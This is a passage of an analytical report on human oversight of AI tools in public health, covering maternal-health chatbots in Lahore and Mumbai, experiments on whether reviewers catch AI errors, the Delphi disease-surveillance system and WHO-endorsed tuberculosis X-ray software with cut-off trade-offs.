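Someone still has to decide which practices are harmful. Doctors in Lahore said that traditional birth attendants told families to put clarified butter mixed with stove soot on a newborn's umbilical cord. Whoever decides whether this is safe should rely on the medical evidence, whatever the family's custom. A person who knows the family could then advise on how to explain the decision, and perhaps persuade the birth attendant to pass it on.

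### Custom and a woman's own choice

Respecting family customs has practical benefits. In Lahore, relatives arranged transport, paid fees and remembered what the doctor said. Indian civil society groups that advised on *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) wanted health chatbots to consider a user's family circumstances and avoid narrowly individual advice. They also said women may be more comfortable asking a chatbot sensitive questions than asking relatives.

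These two wishes can conflict. A pharmacist in the Lahore study recalled that during her first pregnancy, at 19, she told her mother and mother-in-law she was in pain. They told her that the pain was ordinary or that she was making excuses to avoid work. A chatbot that advised her to consult her elders would have sent her back to the people who had dismissed her pain.

Hameed and colleagues argue that a woman can gain support by deferring to relatives, and that designers should not simply treat deference as a failure of independence. This is plausible, since a woman who relies on her husband for the fare to the clinic may lose more than she gains by defying him. But it is a reason to let her decide when to defer, rather than to build a chatbot that assumes she will.

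Their main proposal, layered consent, is a partial solution. A woman chooses what to share and with whom, so her husband might receive reminders about iron tablets but not the rest of her conversation. But a relative who can demand her phone can also demand that she change the setting.

They also suggest that a chatbot welcome a returning user by recalling her earlier concerns, such as low iron. This could make matters worse on a shared phone, where her husband could learn from the greeting that she had asked about contraception. A neutral greeting would be safer, though she would have to explain her situation again.

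The chatbot's contraceptive advice was useful to the newly married woman in Mumbai, who did not want a pregnancy yet. Deva and colleagues count the reply as a failure because it ignored the pressure from her family. A better reply would have kept the advice and added ways to talk to her relatives, without making their approval a condition. This would have respected both her family ties and her choice. A health ministry could apply the same principle more widely by inviting relatives to help with transport and appointments while giving women themselves all the information about their options and warning signs.

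### Who is competent to oversee

Some checks require medical training, but it is not enough for all of them. At the Mumbai charity, a doctor objected to the phrase "daala jata hai" ("is put") in a medically accurate explanation of the contraceptive sponge, because users could find it too explicit. She recommended the word for "use" instead. A software developer pointed out the misreading of "baccha kyu nahi rukta", which he could spot without medical knowledge because he was familiar with how people speak.

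A clinician from outside the community may miss the same things the software misses. Dey and colleagues found that sound local advice in Mumbai lost points on HealthBench, whose criteria OpenAI developed with physicians. Social distance can matter as much as nationality. The gynaecologists in Lahore worked in the same city as their patients, yet described relatives in the consulting room as interference and local healers as rivals. A doctor with that outlook might approve a message telling a woman to ignore her mother-in-law, which could be medically sound but impossible for her to do.

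The doctors' account of local custom may also be incomplete. They stressed the influence of traditional birth attendants, whom patients rarely mentioned to the researchers. The doctors may have exaggerated this influence, or the women may have kept quiet about it in front of university researchers they associated with the hospital. A community health worker the women already knew might find out which.

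*Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* reports a shortage of a different skill, based on interviews with 11 researchers and 10 innovators, mostly from small companies, in 13 countries across Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. The interviewees regarded human oversight as indispensable, but many developers, regulators and researchers in these countries lack formal training in AI ethics and governance. This leads to weak oversight and dependence on foreign experts. One interviewee described a system with 99% accuracy whose usefulness was "just not that much". A foreign specialist might find a flaw in how a team calculated that figure, but could not be expected to know why local nurses had stopped using such a system.

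Few people have medical knowledge, speak the local language well and understand how households make decisions, so for most sensitive messages a ministry would need a small group, such as a doctor, a community health worker and several women from the intended audience. Two participants in the OpenBloom focus groups wanted community members to help write the content as well as test the finished product. Helping to write it would also use the women's knowledge better than rating answers, from which the Mumbai charity learned so little.

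Neither local origin nor a medical degree should count as proof that a reviewer is competent. A ministry could give prospective reviewers a set of real answers that includes known errors, such as the replies about condoms and the baby that would not "stay", and see which errors each reviewer notices. If the doctors catch the error about condoms and the health workers catch the one about the baby, the ministry has good reason to use both groups.

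### Small samples and authors who built the tools

Much of the evidence about these tools comes from the people who made them. The Mumbai study team included some of the charity's staff, and the students in the OpenBloom study assessed an app the researchers had designed. The Lahore paper quotes one of its own authors, a senior consultant, on women's lack of autonomy. IDR's account of escalation relies heavily on the organisations that run the chatbots. These people have an interest in finding that their designs work, so the failures they admit are more persuasive than the successes they report.

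The samples were also unusual. The women in Mumbai were paid to think of questions, and one said she had not considered such matters before taking the job. Their 2,118 questions are therefore better evidence of what the chatbot could handle than of what women would ask unprompted. All 18 women whose details Deva and colleagues list were married, although custom may make it hardest for unmarried women to ask about contraception. The students in the OpenBloom study were not patients seeking care, and the researchers did not record the focus groups, so they relied on field notes.

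The 21 interviewees came from projects funded by Canada's International Development Research Centre, which also provided funding for the study. Each country had only one to three interviewees, so their views cannot represent any country's developers, let alone its health workers or patients.

In Lahore, the researchers recruited only women who had reached a hospital or clinic, so the study left out those who relied entirely on neighbourhood midwives. Most of what it reports about husbands and mothers-in-law comes from wives, doctors and observers. Some of these relatives might have described their involvement as protection, or admitted that they also had questions they did not know how to ask.

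## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch AI errors

Green doubts that human review helps, because people accept some wrong outputs and override some correct ones. Experiments can measure how often people make each mistake, and those rates can be used to calculate whether review leaves fewer errors than the software would make alone.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose software is wrong at rate *e*. Reviewers correct a share *c* of its wrong outputs and wrongly overturn a share *w* of its correct ones. The share of outputs that are still wrong after review is:

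*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

The first part is the errors that reviewers miss, and the second is the errors they introduce. Suppose 5% of 1,000 chatbot replies are wrong (*e*), and reviewers fix 40% of the wrong replies (*c*) but introduce errors into 2% of the correct ones (*w*). They fix 20 of the 50 wrong replies and miss 30, and they introduce errors into 19 of the 950 correct replies. That leaves 49 wrong replies, one fewer than before the ministry paid for 1,000 checks.

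Review reduces errors only if reviewers fix more outputs than they spoil, which happens when *ce* is greater than *w*(1 − *e*). At a 5% error rate, there are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, so *c* must be more than 19 times *w*. Reviewers who overturn 2% of correct outputs must therefore catch more than 38% of wrong ones to reduce errors. The table shows how the required catch rate rises for the same reviewers as the software improves.

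| Software's error rate | Wrong before review | Missed | Newly introduced | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 120 | 16 | 136 |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 19 | 49 |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | about 20 | about 26 |

The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they often aren't. In the last row, reviewers fix 4 errors and create about 20. If the errors they fix are missed emergencies and the errors they create are unnecessary calls to a nurse, a ministry might still want the review, provided a missed emergency does more than about five times as much harm as an unnecessary call.

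Results also depend on which outputs reviewers see. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) makes this point about AI in public services, although its experiment covered one task and one model and did not test reviewers. Suppose a filter selects 100 of the 1,000 replies, and those 100 contain half of the 50 errors. The same reviewers would fix 10 errors and spoil one or two correct replies, leaving about 41 or 42 wrong. That is better than having them read everything, but 25 errors would reach the public unreviewed.

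For real reviewers, *c* and *w* vary. Someone told to be suspicious will probably catch more errors but also wrongly change more correct outputs. A study that reports only how many errors people caught therefore cannot show whether review helped.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial of automation bias among doctors in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o.

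Half the doctors received the model's six recommendations unaltered, while the other half received them after the researchers had inserted errors into three. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Three doctors who did not know which advice each participant had received then marked the participants' reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

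Doctors who received flawed advice still got about 62% of the three cases with planted errors right, assuming the two groups did equally well on the other three cases. This figure overstates how often doctors who read the advice noticed an error, because some of the doctors never looked at it.

The trial had no group working without AI, so it only compares wrong advice with right advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that also measured accuracy without AI. Correct recommendations made an accurate decision much more likely, and incorrect ones reduced accuracy below the unaided level.

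*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues to which the formula can be roughly applied. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column of the table applies the radiologists' accuracy to those 40 images.

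| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Expected errors in 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 15.3 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 14.3 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 11.5 |

Only the most experienced group would have left fewer errors than the software, and the difference would have been small. Many of the errors came from radiologists changing correct suggestions. Some of those changes were probably disagreements between neighbouring categories, which matter less than a missed cancer. The suggestions were simulated, with an error rate of 30%, so the figures do not describe any real product.

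In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from a language model helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. The staff who gain most from the software may be the least able to notice its errors, which is a problem for health programmes that use AI to make up for a lack of specialists.

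A follow-up trial from June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning about the AI's reliability. Seventy-two doctors trained to use AI assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained deliberate errors. For one group, the warning showed the model's accuracy on a standard test, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three other language models supplied the ratings. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors who saw no warning, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

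Design can evidently reduce automation bias, though the true gain might be very small. The trial tested only the whole package, so it is unclear which part worked. The warning also depends on the other models detecting the error. All five models in the Lahore study misread "is the child normal?", so a traffic light based on similar models might have shown green.

Doctors may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in working clinics, where the researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classification program could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors without it. This is some evidence against wholesale copying, but doctors who ignored the chatbot would have produced the same result. The comparison also cannot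 show how many of the chatbot's errors doctors would have caught.

### Overseers and discriminatory recommendations

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied whether people correct unfair advice, as opposed to factual errors such as a wrong diagnosis, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They ran the experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in the summer of 2023, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

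The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to add up numbers against the clock and to play a game in which they could return or keep money lent to them. They used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. Each professional then chose one person from each of 12 pairs, either as an employee or as a borrower, and earned money according to how a chosen applicant had performed.

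About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Those who decided without AI had favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic model, choices shifted against women and Italians. Warning people about discrimination did not stop it from affecting their choices.

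However, even when a model graded one applicant clearly higher, participants picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. They therefore ignored much of the useful advice but still adopted some of its bias, a combination of low *c* and high *w*.

The result is harder to interpret because professionals earned money for choosing a high performer, not for being fair. The generic model was the more accurate predictor (about 91% against 85%), so correcting its bias could cost them money. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants tended to put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. A district health officer whose superiors count only doses delivered might likewise accept a ranking that skips remote settlements, even after noticing the problem.

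In a University of Washington hiring experiment, reported in HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose three of five candidates to interview, sometimes with simulated AI advice that favoured a particular race. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so almost any single choice was defensible. As with Stanford's vaccine list, the bias would have been visible only to someone who looked at many decisions together.

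### Call screeners and a faulty score

The most encouraging evidence comes from a working public service, the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied the hotline in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that gave each case a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool marked the highest-risk cases "mandatory", and staff could decline to investigate those only with a supervisor's approval.

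A technical fault gave the tool some wrong inputs, often zeros, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. Using data on 11,802 calls, De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the staff's decisions.

Staff were good at spotting risk that the tool had underestimated. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but only about 30% of the rest. The investigations supported their judgement. More than half of the investigated families with underestimated scores later received services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

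Staff were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label and 57% of those given it by mistake, so they could tell some wrong labels from right ones.

These figures measure *c* only roughly, because the corrected score was also a prediction, and staff could have good reasons to investigate a family with a low one. Many of the scoring errors were also small. Staff limited the damage by correcting individual cases, but they apparently did not discover the fault in the software. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have found it if the tool had displayed its inputs.

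### People and software compared across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the results. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

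On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

One research team had used the same procedure and AI accuracy for different tasks, which makes the pattern easy to see:

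| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Human involvement raised the error rate from 27% to 31% on the hotel review task but cut it from 27% to 10% on the bird task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well are also better at judging when to trust the software. This hypothesis fits the Allegheny staff, who knew things about the families that the faulty scores did not reflect.

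These experiments mostly predate modern chatbots. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* covering only generative AI, which produces text, images or other content (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It drew on 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is lower than in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. That figure also rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone.

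The newer result is that people and software did better together when they handled different parts of a task. This is a correlation, and the experiments that divided the work this way may also have differed from the rest in other respects. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments of that kind, too few for a firm conclusion. In a measles campaign, software might draft the translations while fluent speakers decide which words could offend, instead of both judging the finished message.

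AI agents also did most of the work on the update, from finding papers to extracting numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and acknowledge that larger independent checks are needed. The results agree with their earlier manual analysis, which makes a gross error less likely.

The results undermine the assumption that adding a person to good software necessarily makes it safer. But reviewers' poor average performance does not justify removing people from every decision. A health ministry often does not know in advance whether its staff or its software will do better, especially in a language nobody has tested. Reviewers who slightly lower average accuracy may also still prevent a rare disaster.

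### When reviewers do better

*Keeping an Eye on AI* breaks error detection into three parts: the error must be detectable, the reviewer must be able to recognise it, and the available intervention must work. Suppose the reviewer has evidence of an error in front of her 80% of the time, recognises 70% of those errors, and can correct 70% of the ones she recognises. She then corrects 39% of all errors, barely above the 38% required in the chatbot example. Improving only one part may not be enough.

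Reviewers can detect an AI's errors when they have information independent of its output. The Allegheny staff had the call and the original records, which were correct even when the score was not. A reviewer of the Mumbai chatbot who saw only its English translations would have lacked such information. The reply about why a baby will not stop crying looks sensible unless the reviewer can read the woman's original question, which was about not getting pregnant.

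A second AI opinion is independent only if the two systems make different mistakes. *Beyond accuracy* cautions that agreement among versions of one model family is not independent evidence. A fluent speaker who has seen only the question would usually be a better check on local meaning than a second AI.

Reviewers also need time to use the information. A nurse who had to approve 1,000 replies in an eight-hour shift would have less than 30 seconds for each. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased reliance on software. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. Yet the doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case and still made mistakes, so time alone is not enough.

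The evidence on feedback is weaker. Participants in the European experiment said they could not judge the AI, or themselves, without knowing how their choices had turned out. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) sensibly recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases, but the experiment did not test this.

Practice may not be enough to teach people to catch AI errors either. In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers describe an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, but in the 2026 update people gained more from AI that provided them. Explanations can also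 increase trust in a wrong answer.

Feedback on public health decisions is often slow and ambiguous. If a district reports few measles cases, the vaccine ranking may have been right, the district may have been lucky, or its clinics may have stopped reporting. Reviewers would probably learn faster from test cases with known answers.

Darapaneni and colleagues recommend making reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's recommendation. The idea is plausible because people cannot anchor on an answer they haven't seen, and any disagreement becomes obvious. But Darapaneni and colleagues cite no trial of it, and the main experiments described above did not isolate its effect. They also suggest requiring a written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, which would make approval less automatic.

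The Allegheny staff had years of practice at making the same decision without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. If a health agency automates a task, its reviewers could therefore get worse as experienced staff leave. Having staff judge a small random sample of cases without the software would preserve some of that skill and help the agency estimate *c* and *w*.

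### How far the findings apply to public health

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises many oversight experiments for using artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of success. The clinical results are most relevant where one person judges one output, such as a chest X-ray, an outbreak alert or a chatbot reply, and less so where a committee approves a ranking of 40 districts, because the error may lie in the definition of need or appear only in the totals.

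The planted errors were also unusually common, affecting half the recommendations in Pakistan and 30% of the later mammograms. Reviewers who see only one error in a hundred recommendations may stop looking for them, so the trials may overstate how many they would catch. But people may take more care when a real child or patient is involved, as De-Arteaga and colleagues point out about their hotline staff. Nobody can tell from these studies which effect would be stronger in a vaccination campaign.

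None of these experiments planted a cultural error, such as a correct medical term that local people find insulting. The nearest equivalent is nationality bias in the European experiment. German and Italian professionals tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and the fair model did not remove this bias. A reviewer from one community could similarly approve a message that insults another.

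The Rajasthan experiment is closer to public health practice because community health workers judged deliberately wrong advice. However, the errors were medical and did not involve the meaning of local words or customs.

The bird experiment gives some reason for optimism, because it suggests that people who know more than the software about a subject can improve its results considerably. A woman from the neighbourhood may know far more than a chatbot about how her neighbours talk, but a doctor from another region may be more like the people who tried to spot fake hotel reviews. A ministry would have to test whether either comparison holds for health messages.

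An experiment could use the same known-error check used to choose reviewers, and randomly assign the chatbot replies to doctors, community health workers, or pairs with one of each. The test would need many cultural errors. If a group caught 4 out of 10, its true detection rate could be from about 12% to 74%, whereas catching 40 out of 100 would narrow the range to about 30% to 50%. The test would also need plenty of correct replies, because without them a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

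## Human review in disease surveillance and screening programmes

Health programmes that routinely use AI differ widely in how much control they give people over it. In a disease surveillance system at Carnegie Mellon University in Pennsylvania, a person checks every event before health officials hear about it. WHO lets tuberculosis programmes use software to read chest X-rays without a human reader. A Swedish breast screening trial falls between the two, because AI decided whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram.

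### How the Delphi system works

Carnegie Mellon's Delphi Research Group collects American health data, such as counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths, for health departments, disease modellers and journalists. A sudden jump in the data may be the start of an outbreak or a reporting mistake. Mistakes can spread if nobody catches them, as when false spikes in case counts produced similar spikes in several forecasts.

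Joshi, Gormley and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System*, describe how the group first used software that raised an alert whenever a figure was unusually far from its recent average, which produced tens of thousands of alerts a day. When the alerts were uninteresting, reviewers could not tell whether little had happened that day or someone had set the alert threshold badly. They abandoned the alerts and searched charts by hand, guided partly by the news, but they missed important events, especially in smaller regions.

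The group then replaced the alerts with a ranking, which works as follows:

1. Each day the software scores up to 5 million data points by how far they depart from the expected value.
2. It lists the data streams, such as hospital admissions in one county, with the most surprising at the top.
3. A reviewer opens a stream and compares it on a chart with the same measure in neighbouring areas, the state and the country.
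4. The reviewer records the type of event, its severity, and whether the point that the software picked out was the source.
5. If several events seem connected, the reviewer can record them together as a "meta-event". One such record noted repeated spikes of respiratory illness in several counties of Puerto Rico.

Reviewers decide for themselves when to stop, depending on how serious the latest events look. People also adjust the software about once a month, for example by changing how it fills in missing data.

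A person therefore reviews every event that Delphi reports, but nobody reads the bottom of the software's ranked list. Reviewers recorded at most 49 events in a session, out of millions of data points. They can reject a false alarm near the top, but they will probably miss an outbreak that the software ranks low unless they hear of it some other way.

### Why health departments refused full automation

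In interviews and discussions with five public health departments, Joshi and colleagues found that a system that ran without people was unacceptable, mainly because reviewers have context that is missing from the data. In their example, software may flag a sharp rise in hospitalisations as an outbreak when the cause is a new policy on how hospitals record them.

Suppose a state's hospitals report 100 COVID-19 admissions a day. The state then tells them to include patients admitted for other reasons who tested positive on the ward, and the next day's figure is 160. A reviewer who has read the instruction can attribute the increase to the new reporting rule. Software that has only the past figures detects a 60% rise, and Joshi and colleagues expect that a model could need several days to adapt to such a change. A health department might issue a public warning in that time.

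This is a good argument for human review only if the reviewer hears about the new rule. Designers could also feed announced rule changes into the software, as Santoro suggests for other local cues. Somebody would still have to call a hospital to find out about an unannounced change.

The departments were also concerned about liability, so they insisted that a person verify all outputs. They also worried that an opaque system might overlook their own regions, since earlier alert methods had penalised small counts and so neglected small populations. Human verification does little about this second concern, because reviewers cannot verify an event that never appears near the top of the list. Reviewers also filtered the list two or three times a day, usually by region or data provider, which can also hide a small county.

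### The three-month evaluation

Before the evaluation, the team publicly registered how it would measure success. Over three months, it added features to the system one at a time and compared the results with those of two earlier methods: a manual search through charts, which reviewers had used for 120 weeks, and a basic version of the ranking with simple charts, which had run for 30 weeks.

Reviewers recorded events 54 times faster with the new system than when they searched charts by hand, which had turned up one or two events per session. The paper's abstract describes this as a gain over "traditional alert-based methods", but the reviewers had already abandoned the alerts.

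The gain over the bare ranking is fivefold in the paper's results and sixfold in its conclusion. Dividing the overall 54-fold gain by these figures implies that the bare ranking alone was 9 to 11 times faster than searching by hand. The rest of the gain came with the maps, filters and comparison charts, so the design of the reviewers' screen seems to have mattered a great deal, as well as the AI.

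Recording events quickly is useful only if the events are real and important, and some evidence suggests they were. Reviewers spent more time on each stream as the team added features, so they were not simply clicking faster. The team also re-examined the meta-events and found that they matched notable public health events. Reviewers made no corrections to their records during the three months, compared with at least three over a similar period with the ranking alone. That could mean the records were accurate, or that nobody went back to check them.

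Only three people reviewed the data. They belonged to the core team that designed the system, and the system's builders also ran the evaluation. Because the phases ran one after another, a seasonal rise in disease could have raised the later counts. The team did not count the outbreaks that reviewers missed, so nobody can calculate how many errors remained after review, which is possible in the experiments on reviewers.

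The evaluation also never tested the software without human reviewers. It is therefore fairly good evidence that a ranking helps a few reviewers cover far more data, but it does not measure how much their checks improved the final reports.

### Tuberculosis screening without a human reader

Tuberculosis is an infectious disease that mainly affects the lungs. About 10.8 million people fell ill with it in 2023, and health services failed to diagnose or report roughly 2.7 million of them. Chest X-rays can help find these people, but many places have few staff trained to read them.

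In its screening guideline, WHO (2021) recommended that software "may be used in place of human readers" to interpret digital chest X-rays of people aged 15 and over. The recommendation covers screening, which looks for disease in people who have not sought care, and triage, which sorts people who come to a clinic. It is conditional, so programmes do not have to adopt it, and WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

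Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. The expert panel behind the recommendation looked at three products, without knowing their brand names, in three independent evaluations. Each product was set to a sensitivity of 90%, and the panel compared its specificity with the accuracy of human readers in the same studies.

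Methodological problems prevented WHO from pooling the results, so it presented them as ranges. Results for both software and human readers varied greatly from place to place. The two sets of ranges overlapped so much that the panel saw little difference between them. The panel added that the readers in the studies may have been more skilled than the general practitioners who interpret X-rays in many clinics, in which case the comparison understates the benefit of software.

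Overlapping ranges are weaker evidence than equal accuracy in the same place, because software could match readers across several countries and still do worse than the readers in one of them. The recommendation also covers only tuberculosis of the lungs that a laboratory can confirm, on X-rays taken from the front or back. At the time, the panel had no data on whether the software could tell tuberculosis from other lung diseases, which a human reader might notice on the same image.

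WHO has since repeated the recommendation in a guideline on tuberculosis and other illnesses (WHO, 2025), and its online guideline still included it unchanged in October 2026. The second edition of WHO's guideline on diagnosis adds recommendations on tests done near the patient, tongue swabs and pooled samples, none of which affects who reads an X-ray.

However, the choice of approved software has grown. In June 2025 WHO announced that six products had met its standards after an independent assessment, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). WHO still did not recommend the software for children under 15. In 2026 it began a pilot that adds tuberculosis X-ray software to its quality assessment of medical devices. The pilot covers only products intended to replace human readers, according to WHO's *Prequalification of Medical Devices*.

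Removing the human reader is easier to defend here than for a health chatbot, because the X-ray does not decide who gets treatment. Someone with a high score first has a laboratory test, usually on sputum, the mucus people cough up from their lungs. KDRTV's *Kenya Showcases AI-Powered Chest X-Ray Tool for Detecting TB at UNGA81* reports that Kenya follows the same sequence and is distributing 80 portable X-ray units with such software across 43 counties. Programmes can also use the laboratory results to count false alarms, but no laboratory test can show whether a translated message has insulted its readers.

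The sputum test cannot catch people whom the software wrongly clears, because they go home without taking it. The programme usually has no record that it missed them.

### Software and expert readers in South Africa

The best recent test of the recommendation comes from communities where health workers searched for undiagnosed tuberculosis. In *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis*, Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025) combined data from five South African studies, covering 2016 to 2023. They compared 501 people with tuberculosis to 938 without it, using laboratory tests as the standard. The software, CAD4TB version 7, scores each X-ray from 0 to 100.

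| Who or what read the X-ray | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Software, cut-off 5 | 90.4% | 44.9% |
| Software, cut-off 10 | 85.4% | 54.1% |
| Experts looking for any abnormality | 85.6% | 49.8% |
| Software, cut-off 24 | 76.2% | 70.6% |
| Experts looking for signs of active tuberculosis | 70.7% | 63.5% |
| Software, cut-off 50 (the maker's setting) | 62.1% | 89.7% |

At suitable cut-offs, the software did at least about as well as the experts. With a cut-off of 10 it found nearly the same share of cases as experts who looked for any abnormality, and it sent slightly fewer healthy people for tests. Neither came close to the target that Scott and colleagues took from WHO, a sensitivity above 90% with a specificity above 70%. (WHO has since published updated targets, in August 2025.)

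The manufacturer's default cut-off would have been a poor choice for these communities because it missed 190 of the 501 people with tuberculosis. A programme that kept the default would have sent those 190 people home. To find 90% of cases, the programme would have needed a cut-off of 5.

The software was also less accurate for people with HIV and people over 55. Scott and colleagues measured accuracy with the area under the curve, the probability that a randomly chosen person with tuberculosis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The figure was 0.76 for people with HIV and 0.85 for people without it, and the gap between people over 55 and younger people was the same size. Both groups are more likely to die of tuberculosis, so mistakes about them are especially serious.

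Accuracy was also lower for people without symptoms, who made up 57% of the cases. Finding such people is one of the main reasons to screen a community. However, among patients who had the full set of tests for infectiousness, a cut-off of 5 detected all 44 who were probably infectious.

The study probably overstates the software's accuracy somewhat. Scott and colleagues chose the cut-offs using the same data they used to measure accuracy, and a cut-off chosen that way usually does a little worse on new patients. In two of the five studies, people without symptoms gave sputum only if a reader or the software had judged their X-ray abnormal. Anyone whose disease was missed by both the reader and the software would not appear among the 501 cases, which raises the apparent sensitivity of both.

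### Ten missed cases or 1,495 tests

Suppose a district uses software to screen 10,000 people, of whom 100 have tuberculosis, and can choose between two cut-offs. The lower cut-off has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and the higher one has 80% sensitivity and 85% specificity. The table counts a case as found when the software sends that person for a sputum test.

| | Lower cut-off | Higher cut-off |
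|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 90 | 80 |
| Cases missed | 10 | 20 |
| Healthy people sent for a test | 2,970 | 1,485 |
| Total tests | 3,060 | 1,565 |

The lower cut-off finds ten more cases and needs 1,495 more tests, or about 150 for each extra case. The average is much lower, at 34 tests for each case found. An official who looked only at the average would underestimate how many tests it takes to find the last ten cases.

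As with the vaccine allocation, calculation alone cannot settle whether saving 1,495 tests justifies missing ten cases. Those ten people may become seriously ill and infect their families. The tests cost money that could pay for other care, and most of the people who take them are healthy. Where neighbours regard tuberculosis as shameful, a healthy person called back for a test may also have to explain it to relatives or an employer. A local health worker may know how difficult that is, which an accuracy table does not show.

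The choice of cut-off also depends on how common the disease is. If 500 of the 10,000 people had tuberculosis, the lower cut-off would find 50 more cases and require 1,475 more tests, or about 30 for each extra case. A ministry could reasonably choose the lower cut-off where tuberculosis is that common and the higher one elsewhere.

Limited laboratory capacity can reverse the choice of cut-off. If the district's laboratory could process only 2,000 samples, it could not test all 3,060 people referred under the lower cut-off. Testing them in random order would reach only about 59 of the 90 people with tuberculosis. Under the higher cut-off, the laboratory could test all 1,565 people referred, including 80 with the disease. The lower cut-off, though more sensitive, would therefore find fewer cases unless staff tested the people with the highest scores first. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis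 Screening and Detection*, a 2026 review, also treats the cut-off as a decision for the programme, based on local prevalence, aims and testing capacity.

Sputum tests miss cases too. Scott and colleagues estimated the results and costs of four strategies using Xpert Ultra, a rapid sputum test, for a group of 10,000 people that included 100 cases.

| Strategy | Sputum tests | Cases diagnosed | People wrongly diagnosed | Cost |
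|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test everyone | 10,000 | 65 | 198 | $305,338 |
| Test scores above 5 | 5,545 | 59 | 109 | $220,036 |
| Test scores above 24 | 2,987 | 50 | 58 | $145,636 |
| Test scores above 50 | 1,082 | 40 | 20 | $89,086 |

Lowering the cut-off from 24 to 5 adds nine correct diagnoses for an additional $74,400, or about $8,300 each. It also adds 51 wrong diagnoses, which would be a reason for caution even if money were unlimited. These costs cover testing and treatment but leave out the infections that undiagnosed patients pass on. Including those infections would strengthen the case for a lower cut-off.

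### Local calibration in practice

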